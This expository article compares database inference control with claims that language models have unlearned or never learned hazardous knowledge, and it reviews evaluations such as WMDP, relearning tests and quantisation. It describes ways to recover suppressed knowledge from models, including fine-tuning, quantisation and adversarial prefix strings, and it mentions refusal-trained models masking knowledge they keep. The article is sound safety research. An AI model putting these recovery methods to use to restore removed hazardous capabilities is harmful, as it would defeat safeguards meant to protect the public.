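# Inference channels and the removal of hazardous knowledge from language models

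## Removal claims and inference channels

A removal claim is a statement that a language model no longer has, or never acquired, some hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Developers mainly support such claims through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses the chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, or data filtering, which leaves the relevant material out of the training text. With either method, a fact missing from the model can still follow from other facts the model has.

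Database researchers have studied the same gap since the 1970s, asking how people who are allowed to see only part of a database work out the protected part. An inference channel is a route from the permitted information to the protected information, and the methods for finding, closing or guarding such channels are called inference control. If those methods apply to language models, someone judging a removal claim could check more than whether the model fails direct questions about the removed topic. It is less clear how far they apply, partly because a model holds its knowledge so differently from a database.

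### Knowledge in the weights

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the predictions fit the training text better. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, was trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and fits in a file of about 61 GiB. The training text is many times larger than that file, so the weights cannot hold a copy of it. The file also has no separate entry for each fact. Training makes the model tend to continue "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima", but the weights that produce this tendency also affect other predictions. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) list methods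 that try to find the weights behind a piece of knowledge, but warn that knowledge in a model is entangled, so it is hard to predict what else a removal will change.

For this reason unlearning usually means more training rather than deleting a record. In gradient ascent, one of the simpler methods, the developer collects texts on the unwanted topic and adjusts each weight in the direction that makes them harder to predict, the reverse of ordinary training. Barez and colleagues define the goal as a model that shows none of the knowledge in that collection and does as well as before on everything unrelated. A harmless fact that supports a hazardous one will probably not be in the collection, in which case the method does not target it.

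Data filtering happens before training. In an experiment that Anthropic described in 2025, researchers used a classifier to score every training document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Because the classifier scored each document separately, a document with nothing hazardous in it stays in the training set, even if hazardous information can be inferred by combining it with others.

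Training a model to refuse certain requests leaves the knowledge in place, though public discussion often confuses refusal with removal. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering in models with published weights, says that the unsafe knowledge remains in the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the model scores of 97.7 and 99.8 out of 100 for refusing two sets of biological and chemical requests. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the same model scored 89.0 in biology and 87.0 in chemistry, where guessing would give about 25. Meta left Anthropic's Claude out of the biological and chemical comparison because Claude refused so many of the questions that its scores would have meant little. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and it makes that knowledge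 harder to measure.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the concern that removing knowledge may weaken refusals, because a model may need some of that knowledge to recognise a request for it. That might be a reason to rely on refusal for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, but it is a much weaker reason for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Removal claims matter most for open-weight models because further training can strip out the refusals and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the developer cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release.

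### Who makes removal claims

Current claims mostly concern filtering. OpenAI states that it filtered the training data of its two gpt-oss models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Meta, describing the first Muse Spark in April 2026, listed training data filtering first among its protections. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering is widespread in production language models and is the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026),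 a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. These claims vary in strength. *Deep Ignorance* describes making models "robustly ignorant", which is a claim about the model. OpenAI's claim is about the data and does not imply that the model lacks the knowledge. To test the model itself, OpenAI separately trained the larger of the two to be as dangerous as it could make it, and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high capability.

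### The inference problem in databases

A multilevel database serves users with different clearances. Every item carries a label, such as unclassified or secret, and the system shows each user only the items their clearance covers. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes the inference problem as users deducing higher-level information from the lower-level data they can see. The information leaks through the meaning of the data, even though nobody breaks in and every access check works as intended.

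*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this. The paper is about deletion rather than clearance, but someone who reads a table after a deletion is in the same position as a user with a low clearance, because both can see every cell except one. In the example, a company keeps records on five employees and deletes the fifth employee's salary band, which was B4.

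| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Location | Salary band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | B4 |
| e2 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | B4 |
| e3 | Ads | SWE | L5 | m10 | NYC | B5 |
| e4 | Infra | SRE | L4 | m12 | SEA | B4 |
| e5 | Ads | SWE | L4 | m10 | NYC | (deleted) |

The company's career ladder ties each level to a narrow pay band. Employee e5 is at level L4, and the other three people at L4 are all in band B4, so e5 is almost certainly in B4 too. If the company also deletes e5's level, e5's manager still indicates the level, because managers supervise people within a limited range of levels, and the level indicates the band. Chakraborty and colleagues write this chain as Manager ⇒ Level ⇒ SalaryBand. Team and title together also indicate the band, because the company standardises pay by job family within a team. Ordinary deletion often fails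 to erase the old value from the disk promptly, but even erasing it would not prevent any of these inferences.

The paths differ in strength. Manager m10 has three other staff, two at L4 and one at L5. If e5's level is removed, someone who knows only the manager can narrow e5's pay to B4 or B5, with B4 more likely. Ashby and colleagues distinguish three kinds of channel. A channel is deductive if a formal proof leads from the visible data to the protected item, as it would here if the career ladder allowed exactly one band per level and e5's level were still visible. It is abductive if the proof works only when the user assumes something extra, for instance that e5 is at the same level as most of the team. It is probabilistic if the user can infer the protected item with a likelihood above some acceptable limit, which someone has to set.

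Rules of this kind need not appear in the design of the database. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a summary of a research project, gives the example of job title and salary. Job title does not determine salary in general, since two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, but it may well do so for junior jobs. An analyst who checks only the declared structure would miss a rule that holds for only some rows.

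Deductive channels can be defined exactly. The deductive closure of a set of facts *K* under a set of rules *R* is the result of applying the rules to the facts, adding any new facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write it Ω(*K*, *R*) and define it as the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing. If *K* is everything that a user may see, a deductive channel to a protected fact exists exactly when that fact is in Ω(*K*, *R*). If the rules for the employee table include a strict career ladder, the closure of the visible cells contains e5's band even though the table does not.

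The closure depends on *R* as much as on *K*. If the list of rules omits the career ladder, the closure no longer includes e5's band, even though nothing in the company has changed and any colleague could still guess it.

### The same problem in a language model

Wu and colleagues, who go on to test unlearning methods on invented families, introduce the problem with three facts. The target fact, the one that the removal should take away, is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. They write each fact as a triplet of two people and a relation:

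- (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), the target fact
- (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)

They also use the rule (X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y), where ∧ means "and". Since Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, the rule gives the target fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child. An unlearning method that deletes only the target therefore achieves little. The model's retained knowledge, meaning everything it still knows afterwards, includes the two supporting facts, and the target is in their deductive closure. A test that asked the model directly who Camila's child is might well record a success.

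The rule does not always hold in real families, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son by an earlier marriage. Most rules about the world have similar exceptions, so a derivation that is a proof in the formalism will often give only a good guess when it uses a model's retained knowledge.

Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts the two supporting facts from the model and combines them, as in the older threat to databases. But a language model can also combine facts itself. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that even after unlearning has succeeded, a model may rebuild the removed capability by "recombining retained benign knowledge". That knowledge would be ordinary science or computing, which a useful model needs and a developer would not want to remove. Partly for this reason, they think unlearning is better suited to privacy requests, where the target is a specific record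 about a person, than to controlling capabilities.

This argument seems right about what could happen, but Barez and colleagues cite no experiment at that point in which a model rebuilt the knowledge it had lost. They write only that this "may" happen, not how often. The family example needs two facts and one rule. A practical capability could need a long chain of inferences with many chances for error, as well as know-how that can't be written as a triplet.

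Removing facts from a language model may do little to its ability to reason with the ones that remain. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has 20.9 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the larger one. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 91.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 92.5% for the larger model. The gap was wider on GPQA, a set of science questions that depends more on knowledge, where it scored 71.5% against 80.1%. OpenAI attributes the weaker result to the model's size. This is only a hint about unlearning, because a small model is not the same as a model that has had knowledge removed.

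The database literature mostly avoided this complication. Ashby and colleagues report that many researchers adopted a closed-world assumption, under which the database must contain both the inferred information and whatever the user infers it from. Ashby and colleagues thought this unrealistic because a real adversary also draws on specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. A database user brings that knowledge from outside, but a language model already contains much of it, along with the facts an evaluator is trying to check, and the evaluator cannot print out either. Wu and colleagues remark that it is difficult even to find the right prompt to test whether a model knows a given fact, and that a poor prompt can make a known fact look absent.

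The table below pairs the database notions with their nearest equivalents in a model.

| Database | Language model | How good the pairing is |
|---|---|---|
| Protected item | Target fact | Good for a single fact. Loose for a capability, which may include skills as well as facts. |
| Deleting a cell | Unlearning or data filtering | Loose. Deletion changes one cell and leaves the others alone. Unlearning can disturb other knowledge, and filtering acts on documents before the model exists. |
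| Stored facts | Retained knowledge | Loose. An administrator can list every cell. An evaluator can only put questions to the model, and may miss things. |
| Rules, such as the link from level to pay band | Connections between facts in the model's subject matter | Loose. An evaluator's list of rules will leave out real connections, and many of those on it hold only usually. |
| The reasoner: a user outside the system | The user, the model, or the two together | Loose. The table of employees draws no conclusions. A model may, and how well it does so differs from one model to the next. |

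## What the usual unlearning tests check

Developers who claim that a model has unlearned a topic usually report two test scores. The score on that topic should have fallen, and the score on everything else should have stayed about the same. For dangerous knowledge, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) uses accuracy on WMDP to measure what the model has lost and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, to measure what it has kept. Some papers report more tests. For example, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses WMDP and three other benchmarks, and also checks whether the removal survives compression of the model.

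Developers who filter their training data have published less. In August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely how they judged whether it worked.

### Three ways a removal can fail

Suppose a developer applies unlearning to the model from the family example, and the model stops answering when someone asks who Camila Flores's child is. The removal could still have failed in three ways:

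- **Suppression.** The weights still hold the fact, and the model would produce it if someone asked differently.
- **Quick return.** A little further training brings the fact back, which matters most for open-weight models.
- **Derivation.** The weights no longer hold the fact, but it follows from Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, both of which the model still knows.

Suppressed facts often return quickly with further training, which may simply restore access to them. But training can also bring back an erased fact by teaching it again. Derivation is a separate problem, because a model may be able to work out a fact from what it still knows, even after unlearning has erased every trace of that fact.

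A model can meet the usual definition of successful unlearning and still be able to derive what was removed. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and concluded that an unlearned model should lose the material chosen for removal (the "unlearn set") and keep everything else. In the family example, "everything else" includes the two supporting facts, so a method that met this goal perfectly would leave the inference channel open.

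### Multiple-choice scores on WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. *ICCU* (2026) breaks the set down into 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The evaluator gives the model the question and the options, then checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as the most likely next token.

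The questions are proxies because a public test of hazardous knowledge would spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about things that are a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of it. They expected a model that lost the precursors and components to lose much of the hazardous knowledge too. As a check, they tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, each model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions.

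That is decent evidence that unlearning carries over from the public questions to more sensitive ones of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that unlearning prevents inference. A precursor works like a supporting fact, so removing it closes the channels that run through it, but other channels may remain. In the employee table, e5's salary band could still be inferred from team and title after e5's level was deleted.

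The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which has since become a standard method for comparison. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

*L* = E‖*M*(*x*_f) − *c*·*u*‖² + α·E‖*M*(*x*_r) − *M*₀(*x*_r)‖²

*M*(*x*) stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model being trained reads text *x*, *M*₀(*x*) for the original model's activations at that layer, and E for an average over texts. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous texts *x*_f towards a random direction *u*, and *c* sets how far. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary texts *x*_r close to their original values, and α sets the weight of this term. RMU therefore disrupts how the model processes hazardous text. The formula doesn't target the place where a fact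 is stored, which is a reason to suspect that RMU suppresses knowledge rather than removing it.

RMU looks very good on the usual pair of scores. In an early version of the paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and chose the direction by contrasting prompts about novices and experts. That version lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Results vary by model, though. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and retained ability into one score between 0 and 1. RMU raised that score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, but left it at 0.30 on Qwen2.5-7B and raised it only from 0.27 to 0.28 on Olmo3-7B.

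The MMLU average also hides some damage. CUT greatly lowered the scores on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the removed topics. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) calls such related but safe material "boundary knowledge", and warns that a model can lose much of it while its overall MMLU score stays high. Supporting facts are likely to be boundary knowledge, so a crude method might close some inference channels by accident, and neither of the usual scores would show it.

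A WMDP score can also overstate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the total. Without those questions, the study's unfiltered model dropped from 52.8% to 43.2%, and its most heavily filtered model from 39.9% to 34.7%. So a model may know less than a score of 40% suggests, or it may score 25% because it has stopped picking the right letter, even though it still has the knowledge.

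### Open-ended answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, which first appeared in 2025 and is due at a conference in February 2027. Besides measuring the multiple-choice score, they had the model write its answers and used a second model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The figures below are the share of written answers judged to imply it.

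| Type of method | What the training does | Share of written answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No unlearning | 0.70 |
| Divergence-driven (5 methods, including NPO) | Pushes predictions on the removed texts away from the original model's | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Representation misalignment (4 methods) | Scrambles activations on the removed texts | RMU 0.16, RR 0.18, RMU+LAT 0.21, TAR 0.00 |
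| Rejection-based (3 methods) | Trains the model to decline or to answer like a novice | IDK+AP 0.07, DPO 0.24, ELM 0.38 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) and RMU score about the same on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, at 28% and 27%. NPO looks much better on written answers, scoring 0.02 against RMU's 0.16. However, the NPO answer that Fan and colleagues print is one meaningless fragment repeated over and over. The NPO model also scored 46% on MMLU against RMU's 60%, and did much worse on tests of instruction following and arithmetic. A model that can't write a sentence will pass an open-ended test of forgetting, so an assessor should ask to read some of the answers.

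The figures for the other methods are also harder to interpret than they look. The printed example includes the four answer options in the question. If all the questions did, a model that guessed in clear English would score around 0.25, so RMU's 0.16 would not suggest surviving knowledge, though ELM's 0.38 still would.

Methods that train a model to decline are also hard to test, because a model that only suppresses the knowledge would decline too. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that IDK+AP can produce a high refusal rate while the model keeps much of the target knowledge, and calls this retained knowledge "masked knowledge". The paper proposes following each refusal with a second question to see whether the refusal holds.

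### Invented authors and real books

In two other common benchmarks, the evaluator first fine-tunes a model on chosen material (gives it a short round of extra training), then applies unlearning to part of that material and tests what is left. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses text from the Harry Potter books and BBC News. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the usual measures on MUSE are whether the model can reproduce the removed text word for word, whether it can answer questions about that text, and whether it can still answer questions about the rest.

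The advantage is that the evaluator knows exactly what the model learned and needs little compute to train a second model without the removed part for comparison. But Fan and colleagues found that the initial fine-tuning already damages the model's general abilities, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the unlearning itself did. They add that these benchmarks mostly address privacy, where the aim is to remove particular data rather than a capability.

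Training a model on some TOFU questions can help it answer others, even though facts about invented authors should also be independent of one another, leaving little to derive. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Training it on as few as 100 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on others it had never seen. The model may have picked up regularities in how the authors were invented or in how the questions were written. In either case, an evaluator who retrained an unlearned model on one part of TOFU and saw its score rise on another could mistake good guessing for knowledge that had survived unlearning.

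### Probes and quantisation

An evaluator with access to the weights can examine the model's activations as well as its answers. One way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the right option from the activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. On the unlearned models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers took this as a sign that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

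Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, disagree. They point out that probes also fail on RMU models, even though other researchers have obtained the supposedly removed answers from those models by prompting. A probe uses only the activations, which RMU scrambles. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of removal, although its success would be good evidence of suppression.

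More recent work compares internal states more broadly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models can pass tests of their output while recoverable traces remain in their internal layers, and recommends judging them against a model retrained without the removed data. Such retraining is rarely affordable for large models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examines what kind of change unlearning made to the weights, and whether it also affected related knowledge that should have stayed.

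Quantisation is a simpler check. People often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, and if unlearning moved the weights only slightly, the rounding may undo it. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, rounding an NPO model to 4 bits, without any training, raised its score on questions about the removed books from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100. On WMDP, however, the NPO model stayed at 28% at every precision. Passing a quantisation test on one benchmark is therefore little reason to expect the same method to pass on another.

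### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the evaluator trains the unlearned model further and measures how fast the removed knowledge returns. Fan and colleagues trained for 100 steps on the removed texts in one version and for 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, in another. Both versions weakened the removal, the first more than the second. The second is easier to interpret because its training data can't have taught the model the answers.

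*Deep Ignorance* ran a similar check with ordinary encyclopaedia text. Circuit breaking (RR in the table above) quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data did not change. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model might therefore accidentally undo this kind of unlearning.

When a test trains the model on text about the removed topic, the main difficulty is deciding how fast the model must relearn it to show that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger point out that a number of training steps is hard to interpret without a baseline, since any model will learn a subject from enough material. A model that never had the knowledge can serve as that baseline. According to *Deep Ignorance*, earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer, while its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the topic. Recovery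 within a few hundred steps therefore looks much more like regaining stored knowledge than learning from scratch. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and training settings.

### Separating storage from derivation

Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't need such a baseline. They randomly split the facts that a method was meant to remove into a training part, *T*, and a checking part, *V*, then fine-tune the unlearned model on *T* alone and test it on *V*. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, so training on *T* should not teach the model anything about *V*. If the model then gets *V* right, its weights must still have held those facts after unlearning.

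They define removal strictly. Suppose an unlearning method is meant to remove the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. It has done so only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, if the true answer had been the other year. They write this as *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where *Y* is the answer, θ the trained weights, *U* the unlearning method, and *I* the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

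They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the removed texts with ordinary training on the rest. Three of their datasets covered things the model had learned in its original training, namely the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For the fourth they made up names and birth years and taught them to the model first. They trained on 628 facts at a time and checked another 157. The result is a recovery rate:

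recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after training on *T*) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same training)

When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate for everything learned in the original training was at least 88% with all three methods. Unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger turned RMU up until the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten.

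RMU again had a high recovery rate on the invented birthdays, but the other two methods stayed under 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same training, so those two methods came close to real removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If so, TOFU and MUSE, which also fine-tune the model first, may make unlearning methods look better than they would on knowledge from the original training.

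A low recovery rate would not prove that a fact was gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also excludes derivation by design, since it requires facts that can't be guessed from the rest of what the model learned. The identity of Camila's child doesn't qualify as long as the model knows who her husband and Wyatt's father are. When Deeb and Roger adapted WMDP, they dropped questions that relied on skills or shared information with other questions, and they say that the test does not cover capabilities such as coding. A method could get the best possible score on this test and still leave every target fact derivable.

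Later work has mostly supported their view of storage. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to wreck the model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) still found rapid relearning on TOFU after gradient ascent, NPO and training to say "I don't know". Models treated with its own method resisted relearning for longer, though not as long as a model retrained without the data. Fan and colleagues found that most methods designed to withstand further training do so better than the plain versions. Unlearning has improved, but filtering still gives the strongest resistance to further training.

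### Tests that supply the answer

Much of the evidence that unlearning fails comes from intensive attempts to recover the knowledge. Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests are inconclusive because they may add information to the model or because their results depend on the answer format.

A clear example of the format problem comes from a test that searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. Such a string brought accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 53.9% when the model's answer was taken to be the letter it gave the highest probability. Accuracy was only 26.3%, about what guessing would give, when the answer was taken from the text the model wrote. Relearning tests have a similar weakness. The model recovers faster when the new training data has the same format as the data used for unlearning, so the result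 depends partly on how much the evaluator knows about the unlearning method.

They estimate that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can add about 1,500 bits of information. The right answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions come to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. I would not conclude much from this calculation alone.

 

The searchers fitted the string to fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues also prepared a string of this kind on a copy of a small model, after the copy had memorised the test. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This fits their explanation, but the string may only have helped a weak model choose between answer letters.

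They propose two principles for future tests:

- **Minimal information injection.** An evaluation should add as little information as possible to the model. Evaluators should measure how much they add and keep to a stated budget.
- **Downstream task awareness.** An evaluation should cover the ways in which people will really use the model. Evaluators should report results for several answer formats side by side.

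Deeb and Roger's test does fairly well on the first principle, since it trains only on facts that should not reveal the others. It does less well on the second, because it uses multiple-choice questions for both retraining and checking. Some of the recovery on WMDP could come from the model relearning how to exploit the options. That explanation is less likely for the questions about the years of historical events, where the length of an option doesn't hint at the answer.

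### Derivation in the usual tests

WMDP or an open-ended test will count a removed fact as known if the model derives it and gives it as an answer, but the score will not show whether the model remembered the fact or derived it. The usual procedures also leave little room for derivation. Li and colleagues take the most likely answer letter before the model has written anything. Fan and colleagues put two examples of short answers before each question. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the same questions might give higher scores under normal use. Evaluators should allow for that under the principle of downstream task awareness.

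The principle of minimal information injection limits how evaluators can test whether a model can derive removed knowledge. If the prompt lists the supporting facts, the test shows only that the model can combine them, not that it still knows them. A fair test would have to let the model supply those facts itself.

A few evaluations do test derivation, including benchmarks of multi-step questions and Wu and colleagues' invented families. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests it in AI agents that keep a memory of past conversations. In one type of request, the user asks the agent to forget a conclusion that nobody stated in the conversation. The memory has no entry to delete, so the benchmark checks only whether the conclusion comes up afterwards. This is the database inference problem in a new setting, but it concerns stored conversations rather than knowledge in the weights.

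| Test | Can it show suppression? | Can it show quick return? | Can it show derivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | Only if the right letter still comes out | No | Not separately from memory, and the model has no room to reason |
| Open-ended answers | Sometimes, but a low score may mean a broken model | No | Not separately from memory, though the model could reason if allowed to |
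| TOFU and MUSE | Sometimes, for facts taught by fine-tuning | Only with a relearning test added | Hardly, since the tests do not ask for it |
| Linear probes | Yes if the probe succeeds, but failure means little | No | No |
| Quantisation | Yes if the knowledge returns, but a pass may not carry over | No | No |
| Relearning | Often, but the training may have taught the facts again | Yes | No |
| Deeb and Roger's split | Yes, for facts that can't be guessed from others | Yes, after training on related facts | No, because it excludes derivable facts |

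## Stating what must not be derivable, and compared with what

To decide whether a removed fact is still derivable, an evaluator needs a secrecy policy, which is an explicit list of what a user must not be able to learn. The evaluator also needs a reference point, which is what the user could have inferred anyway. For example, someone who knows that most engineers at a company earn band B4 can make a decent guess at employee e5's pay without opening the employee table, so it would be odd to treat that guess as a leak from the table.

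### How a database states its secrets

Database designers usually write the policy as labels on the data. Ashby and colleagues illustrate the main types with an invented contractor, the Acme Technology Company. The simplest labels restrict single values. Anyone at Acme can read most of an employee's record, but not the home address or phone number. A label can also hide that something exists, which is stricter than hiding its content. Acme hides both which platform a research project targets and the fact that its projects have target platforms, because a reader could infer something from that fact alone.

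Other labels restrict a link between two harmless values. Acme leaves employees' names and bare salary figures open but restricts the pairing of the two. The designer can enforce this fairly easily by moving the pairings to a separate table with its own label. The target fact in Wu and colleagues' family example is a secret of this kind. The model may retain the fact that Camila Flores and Wyatt Ross exist, as long as it does not connect them as parent and child.

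Labels on collections are much harder to get right. An intelligence agency's phone book is classified even though each entry in it is unclassified. Similarly, Acme lets anyone look up what one employee studied but restricts the full list of degrees, which could reveal which sensitive technologies the company works on. Ashby and colleagues suggest that this inference could take the degrees of ten employees, ten per cent of them, or everyone on one project, and point out that nobody can enforce the rule until someone chooses a threshold. Some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound, but organisations adopt them because restricting every entry would stop people from doing their jobs.

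The right restrictions depend on what the collection would reveal. The phone book might give away the size of the agency or the names of a few special employees. An army that classifies the full list of its units probably wants to hide its fighting strength. Hiding the combat units may not be enough, because someone might estimate that strength from the communications units.

Once the policy exists, the strictest test of it is short. Let *S* be the set of secrets, *K* everything the user knows, and *R* the rules that connect facts. No secret leaks by deduction if

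*S* ∩ Ω(*K*, *R*) = ∅

which means that no secret is in the deductive closure of what the user knows. Ashby and colleagues describe a similar test by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in which an inference problem exists whenever the data a user knows overlaps with the data the user may not see. Denning's version counts knowledge from outside the database as well as earlier answers from it. A user may therefore fail the test before asking the database anything.

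### What unlearning uses instead

An unlearning method needs documents to train against, and evaluating it requires questions. In practice, these documents and questions serve as the policy, and often nobody writes down the secrets they are meant to represent. Ashby and colleagues complain about the same habit among database designers, who often label tables without describing the information they want to protect.

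Developers have a reason to be vague, because a precise list of hazardous facts would itself be hazardous. WMDP uses proxy questions for the same reason. But when they are vague, the public cannot see what their removal claims cover. An outside assessor would have to read the list in confidence.

Even a precise list would leave open what it means to remove something. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. Most arise because people treat the training data, the knowledge a model gains from it and the model's behaviour as one thing.

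Removing data may not remove the knowledge, because models generalise. A developer can delete every document that contains a certain phone number and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still produce the number because it has learned so much about other phone numbers. A developer who wants to stop an image model from drawing Spiderman could delete the copyrighted pictures but miss photos of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would discard a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. Bogen and colleagues argue similarly that some hazardous chemistry facts follow from a high-school curriculum, but that removing the whole curriculum would go too far.

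Changing a model's behaviour may not remove the data or the knowledge. A filter can stop an answer from reaching the user while the weights still hold the information, so a filter would not satisfy a law that requires deletion. Bogen and colleagues suspect that people's real concern is often suppressing outputs. That may be true of a chatbot on a company's own servers, but they also note that an open-weight model cannot enforce such filters by itself.

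A policy that covers only the model's knowledge would miss secrets that a user can infer by combining that knowledge with their own. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user who types in that person's address and a few other public details may still get a good guess about the person's health, because the model has learned from similar people. Users can also combine harmless answers after the conversation ends, which no change to the weights can prevent. Separately, unlearning can damage knowledge nobody meant to remove, as the falls in virology and computer security scores showed.

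Bogen and colleagues add that many potential safety problems come from innocuous data that someone can assemble into something dangerous. If so, hazardous knowledge is often more like the phone book, which is sensitive only as a collection, than the salary, which is a single secret fact. An evaluator who checks a list of single facts is testing the kind of secret that is easiest to check, which may not be the kind that matters.

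Work on the legal right to deletion faces a similar difficulty. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines what an organisation must do when someone asks it to delete their data. The definition implicitly requires the organisation to track how it uses each person's data. It also assumes that the deleted data has not influenced anything else the organisation stores, unless the person has that deleted too. Ordinary training text does not meet this assumption, because a scientific paper may influence reviews, textbooks and forum posts. A developer who filters out the paper has no record of which other documents repeat its findings.

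### Why nobody can promise that users learn nothing

Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful statistical database can guarantee, in general, that a user learns nothing about the secret. This would be the most natural promise, and the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed it as a goal for such databases in 1977. Under his proposal, access to the database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it.

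The obstacle is outside information. Suppose the radio presenter Terry Gross's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little from that alone, but with access to the database they can work out her height, even if her own data is not in it.

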